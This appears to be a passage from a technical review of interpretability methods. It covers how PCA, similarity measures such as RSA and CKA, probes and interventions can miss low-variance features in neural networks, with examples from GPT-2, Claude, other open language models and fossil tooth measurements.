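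Two further measurements of GPT-2's position vectors fit the packing argument. Their cosines ring, and their lengths vary only moderately after the first 100 positions (Gibson, 2025), so the vectors lie roughly on a sphere, as in the physical model. But learned position vectors don't always ring. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, found waves like GPT-2's in the OPT language model with 350 million parameters, but not in the smaller or larger OPT models they examined. GPT-2 models trained only on neuroscience articles had the same architecture as the original but a different pattern. A difference in ringing between two networks is therefore weak evidence about their designs.

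*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest counterpart to the test of boundary heads. It used the weights of GPT-2's first layer to split the layer's attention scores into parts that depend on tokens and parts that depend on positions. The part that compares two positions was wavy. Together with a part that rises steadily with position, it favoured nearby tokens. The wave almost disappeared when the softmax function turned the scores into shares of attention, so most of its peaks and troughs have little effect on those shares.

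Interventions on the position vectors have mostly had small effects. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) swapped the position vectors of different words in a prompt. If the heads that pick out the letters of an acronym relied on these vectors, they should have switched to the other word, but they largely didn't. Averaging the vectors in groups of ten neighbouring positions also leaves GPT-2's output almost unchanged. The averaged vectors still form a helix, so this shows only that the model doesn't need the exact vectors. The swap is more like the replacement of counts in Claude, because it puts each word at the other's place on the helix. Replacing the counts changed Claude's behaviour accordingly, whereas the swap had little effect on the acronym heads. Other heads in GPT-2 may still use the helix.

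### More models and earlier checkpoints

Gurnee and colleagues studied one finished model, so they can't say when the curve formed or whether it depends on the architecture. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for it in several families of open transformers, using texts with lines of 150 characters:

| Model | Correct line breaks | Best R² for the count | Variance on PC1–3 |
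|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (all sizes for line breaks) | 12–20% | 0.36 | 79% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 94% |

The largest GPT-2 did far worse than the much smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech attributes this to training text rather than size, but the two families also differ in design, so the comparison can't isolate either cause. The two Pythia models have nearly equal R² values but very different accuracies, so a readable count isn't sufficient for the task.

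T-Tech also measured how the counts turn around the origin in the plane of PC1 and PC2. In the stronger models, the fitted period was about 155, close to the line length, but this doesn't show that the models learned a cycle of that length. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average turn was 1.94 degrees per step, or at most 289 degrees over the whole line. That is less than a full circle and close to the 260 degrees of the horseshoe of six ordered items in the previous section. If the period shrank to about 80 when the analysis was repeated with 80-character lines, it would probably reflect the range of counts given to PCA. T-Tech made no interventions.

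Researchers could better study how the curve develops by measuring line-break accuracy, ringing, and the alignment between count and width at each public checkpoint of Pythia-410m. If the curve forms long before any attention head aligns count with width, it can't have developed only to help compare them. The nine additional runs of this model would show whether the order of events depends on the seed.

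A recurrent network such as Mamba would test the role of attention. In Claude, five heads in the first layer each produce outputs that lie almost on a straight line, and only their sum is curved. Mamba has no heads to add up or rotate, and could instead add each token's length to a running total. If its counts still formed a ringing curve, that would favour the packing argument, while a straight line would suggest that the curve in Claude exists to help attention. The small Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models that Michaelov and colleagues trained on identical text suit this comparison, but they may be too weak for the task, since even the original Pythia-160m places only 36% of line breaks correctly.

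## What the leading principal components leave out

Gurnee and colleagues found the character count in Claude because they were looking for it and averaged out most other differences before applying PCA. Without such a target, PCA shows whatever varies most in a representation, and a network may depend just as much on something that varies little.

### An easy feature and a hard one

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks consistently represent some features with far more variance than others they compute equally well. Its main evidence comes from earlier experiments at Google DeepMind, reported in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024).

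In the basic experiment, a fully connected network with four hidden layers received a list of zeros and ones and gave two yes-or-no answers. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The remaining inputs were noise. The trained network gave both answers perfectly on new data, calculating each as a weighted sum of the same 64 units in its last hidden layer.

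The hard feature is a four-input version of exclusive-or (XOR). The XOR of two inputs is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. No single weighted sum with a threshold can calculate this, because if each input alone pushed the sum over the threshold, both together would too. The network therefore has to build intermediate features first.

Lampinen and colleagues measured how strongly the last hidden layer represented a feature by predicting the layer's activations from the feature's value alone and calculating the share of total variance explained. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance, and the hard one about 5%.

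On a plot of PC1 and PC2, the inputs formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature was invisible because it appeared on PC3. When the network also had to learn two, three or four easy features, the hard one moved to PC4, PC5 and PC6 respectively. The plot would pass the usual check, because PC1 has at least as much variance as any other direction and so must hold over half the variance. But when the researchers kept only the first two components and passed the result to the output layer, accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature and fell to chance on the hard one. Recovering the hard feature took at least four components.

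A network can output a binary feature perfectly even if the feature explains only 5% of the variance, because the feature's two values only need to be well separated along the output's own direction. For a feature that is 1 half the time, the variance explained grows with the square of the distance between the average representations for the two values, so a tenfold difference in variance is only about a threefold difference in distance.

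### Why the hard feature gets less variance

One reason is that there are several ways to compute XOR:

| X | Y | XOR | OR | AND | Only X | Only Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two networks can compute XOR exactly using different units. One might have a unit for OR and a unit for AND, and subtract AND from OR. Another might have units for "only X" and "only Y", and add them. If all four inputs are equally common, XOR explains only a third of the variance in either layer, because the units also distinguish inputs that have the same answer. In a layer that only copies X, X explains all of the variance.

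Lampinen and colleagues tested this explanation by counting the variance explained by every combination of the hard feature's inputs, instead of only by the final answer. They also tested whether learning order matters by training the network to master the hard feature before adding the easy one. Neither change alone closed the gap, but both together did, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance. This way of counting favours the hard feature, because its four inputs have 16 combinations, which can account for up to 15 directions of variance, while the easy feature can account for only one.

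Rare features also explained less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks learn common features earlier because those features appear in more weight updates. But part of the effect comes from how variance is calculated. If the two values are equally far apart for two features, the one present in 10% of the inputs has only 36% as much variance as the one present in half of them (0.1 × 0.9 against 0.5 × 0.5).

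### What a series of checkpoints would show

The network mastered the easy feature almost immediately, but the variance of that feature kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was getting better at the hard feature. On a PCA plot of successive checkpoints, the two clusters for the easy feature would therefore move apart during this period. A reader would probably conclude that the network was still learning the easy feature, when it was actually improving on the hard feature, along an axis outside the plot. Fitting PCA jointly to all checkpoints, or only to the last one, would not help, because the easy feature dominates the late checkpoints.

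The effects of learning order can also persist. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to recognize patterns in strings of letters, adding one pattern at a time. In the encoder, the part that reads the string, the ranking of the patterns by variance changed little after the first few were added. Two networks could therefore end up with the same abilities but different similarity matrices because they learned in different orders. This may explain some of the difference Mutlu found between networks that learned two groups of digits in opposite orders.

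### Different plots, same abilities

The choice of architecture can change which feature dominates. Lampinen and colleagues trained convolutional networks without skip connections and ResNet-18 networks to name the colour, texture and shape of an object. They measured the variance in the layer that pools information from the whole image:

| Network | Images | Features with the most variance |
|---|---|---|
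| Convolutional, no skip connections | One object | Colour |
| ResNet-18 | One object | Shape |
| Both | Three objects | Colour and texture |

For images containing a single object, a similarity matrix would group the images mostly by colour in the first network and by shape in the second. Both networks can identify both colour and shape, so this difference would not mean that one recognizes only colours and the other only shapes.

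Learning order can't explain the ResNet's preference for shape, because both architectures learned colour first and shape last. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that skip connections may favour features that cover a larger area. But skip connections did not have a similar effect in fully connected networks, and adding two irrelevant objects to the image made the ResNet favour colour and texture. The preference therefore depends on both the architecture and the task.

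Deeper fully connected networks also had a larger gap between easy and hard features, while width made little difference. With a moderate amount of dropout, which switches off random units during training, networks trained with Adam ended up slightly favouring the hard feature, but those trained with SGD did not. Even with Adam, networks still favoured the easy feature at earlier checkpoints where they already performed well on the hard one.

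### Similar matrices, different abilities

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the entries of two item-by-item matrices. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. A researcher who looked only at the matrices could miss that the network trained on the easy feature had not learned the hard one.

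Some networks trained on the same hard features even looked less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. The XOR table shows how this can happen. The layer with OR and AND has a CKA of only 0.2 with the layer that has "only X" and "only Y", although both compute XOR. Each has a CKA of 0.63 with a layer that passes on X and Y unchanged. Changing the measure may not help much, because RSA gave similar results with cosine distance, and CKA also gives the most weight to high-variance directions.

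A related problem is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features' directions overlap. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) derives formulas for how much this lowers the scores of RSA, linear CKA and regression. Suppose two networks each represent three independent features of equal variance with two units. Network A represents feature 1 on one unit and features 2 and 3 in opposite directions on the other. Network B represents features 1 and 2 in opposite directions on one unit and feature 3 on the other. With many inputs, the linear CKA between A and B is 0.60. A third network that represents only features 1 and 2, with one unit each, scores higher with A (0.63), even though it lacks feature 3, which A and B both represent.

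Training a sparse autoencoder on each network and comparing the resulting features can raise the agreement. But Lampinen and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders have a similar bias. They are trained to minimize squared error, and reconstructing a high-variance feature reduces that error more than reconstructing a low-variance one.

### Low-variance directions in language models

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, tested how much GPT-2 depends on its leading components by removing all the others in six of its 12 blocks. Perplexity on held-out text rose sharply:

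| Components kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | About 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | About 99% | 524 |
| 256 | About 99.9% | 145 |
| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

These percentages look high partly because GPT-2 has a few dominant coordinates, which hardly affect its predictions. Errors from six blocks also add up, so simplifying a single layer does less harm than the table shows.

Salfati explains the result by defining a direction's importance as its variance times the model's sensitivity to it, and reports that sensitivity is about the same in every direction. But if sensitivity is about the same, the high-variance directions would be the most important, so the formula doesn't explain the result.

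*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a more specific case in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's vector for each concept into a combination of 16 directions that tend to make the model say particular words, now or later, and a remainder. The combination typically held only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance.

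When the researchers replaced one concept with another using only the small part, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they used only the remainder, with a change of the same size, the new concept was in the top five in 5% of trials. They had chosen the 16 directions for their effect on words, so the small part should have some advantage in a naming task, and the remainder may matter more for other tasks. Still, a plot that captured 93% of each concept's variance could miss nearly everything that determines which word the model outputs.

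### A ring in fossil teeth

Even when two components hold nearly all the variance, they may not show the shape of the data clearly. Marchetti (2026), in *Beyond Explained Variance*, argues this using nine measurements of each of 88 fossil teeth from *Kuehneotherium*, an early mammal. PC1 and PC2 held 93.7% of the variance in the standardized measurements. The PCA plot seemed to show a compact group in its lower half, which an earlier analysis had interpreted as one species.

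Marchetti instead found a ring, using cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity). It appeared in t-SNE maps at every perplexity setting from 12 upwards, but not when t-SNE used ordinary distance. Persistent homology, the search for long-lasting loops used on modular addition, gave a similar result:

| Distance | Main loop appears at | Loop closes at |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary | 1.57 | 1.89 |

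Cosine distance and ordinary distance have different scales, so ratios are more informative than differences. The loop lasted until the distance had grown about fivefold with cosine distance, but only 1.2-fold with ordinary distance.

Marchetti also estimated the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to say where a point lies within the data. It is 1 for a ring and 2 for a filled disc. Four PCA-based methods all gave 2. One of them, the participation ratio, is

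(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ are the eigenvalues. It comes to about 1.7 here, which rounds to 2. Marchetti concluded that the true dimension is 1, because PCA overestimates the dimension of curved data. This assumes the ring that it is meant to support, since a flat, filled cloud would also give 2.

The choice of distance creates a further problem. Cosine distance ignores how far each point is from the centre, so it turns a filled disc into a ring. Marchetti's final test has the same weakness. If points are spread evenly around a circle, the distribution of their cosine distances y is

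f(y) = 1 / (π √(y(2 − y)))

which has peaks near 0 and 2. The teeth showed a roughly similar pattern with two peaks. But a round, filled cloud centred on zero has exactly the same distribution, because its directions are also spread evenly.

The PCA plot keeps nearly all the variance, so it should show any large ring in ordinary distance. The ring is therefore better evidence about the directions of the points than about their positions. A simple control would be to draw 88 random points from a normal distribution with the same covariances and repeat the analysis. Marchetti reports no such control and doesn't claim that the ring has biological meaning.

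The leading principal components can still miss structure that explains little of the variance. If two unrelated properties account for 94% of the variance in a network's representations of the months, and a ring accounts for the other 6%, a plot of PC1 and PC2 will not show the ring. PCA can also hide circles of equal size by mixing them, as in modular addition.

### When variance is a useful guide

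Lampinen and colleagues don't conclude that researchers should ignore variance. The easy feature controls one of the network's answers. The two answers depend on only two directions in the 64-unit layer, so most of the others are irrelevant to what the network does, and a method that weighted every direction equally would mostly amplify noise.

Variance can also affect what a network learns next. The researchers trained new classifiers on the finished representations to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. A difference in variance between two architectures may therefore matter for later training even if their current abilities are the same. This is a good reason to investigate high-variance features, but it doesn't justify dismissing features with low variance.

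### Probes and interventions

Weak features are easier to find with a probe (unrelated to the probe set), which is a classifier trained on frozen representations to predict a chosen property. A linear probe could recover the hard feature perfectly, because the network's own output layer does so with a weighted sum. Training a probe at every checkpoint would show when the feature becomes available, whichever component it lies on.

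But a successful probe doesn't show that the network learned the property or uses it. Suppose a layer passes on X and Y, and the network's only task is to report X. A linear probe can still recover Y, and even "X or Y", from that layer. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, a probe could predict the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar result for chess, where probes on an untrained model scored 0.89 at predicting whether a player could still castle, because the ability to castle is related to the move number and to the way the game is written down.

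Researchers should therefore run the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture. This is especially important when they compare architectures, since some may preserve more of the input than others before any training. A higher score on the trained network suggests that training made the property easier to read, but not that the network uses it.

An intervention can test whether a network's answers depend on how it represents a feature. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference between the average representations of each feature's two values, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This reversed the network's answer for one feature on every test item without affecting its answer for the other, except when they made extremely large changes to the hard feature. Reversing the answer for the hard feature took a smaller change, as expected, since its two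 values were closer together.

Interventions can also miss weak features, because researchers often choose what to test by looking at PCA plots or correlations. A strong intervention on one feature can override another that normally contributes to the same answer. A failed probe doesn't prove that information is absent, either. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which makes it possible to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A system that worked this way could use information that no simple probe would find.

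Researchers can keep only the plotted components and measure performance on each task separately. This check exposed the loss in the network with two answers, and it doesn't require guessing the missing feature. For a language model, however, it covers only the tasks that researchers think to include.
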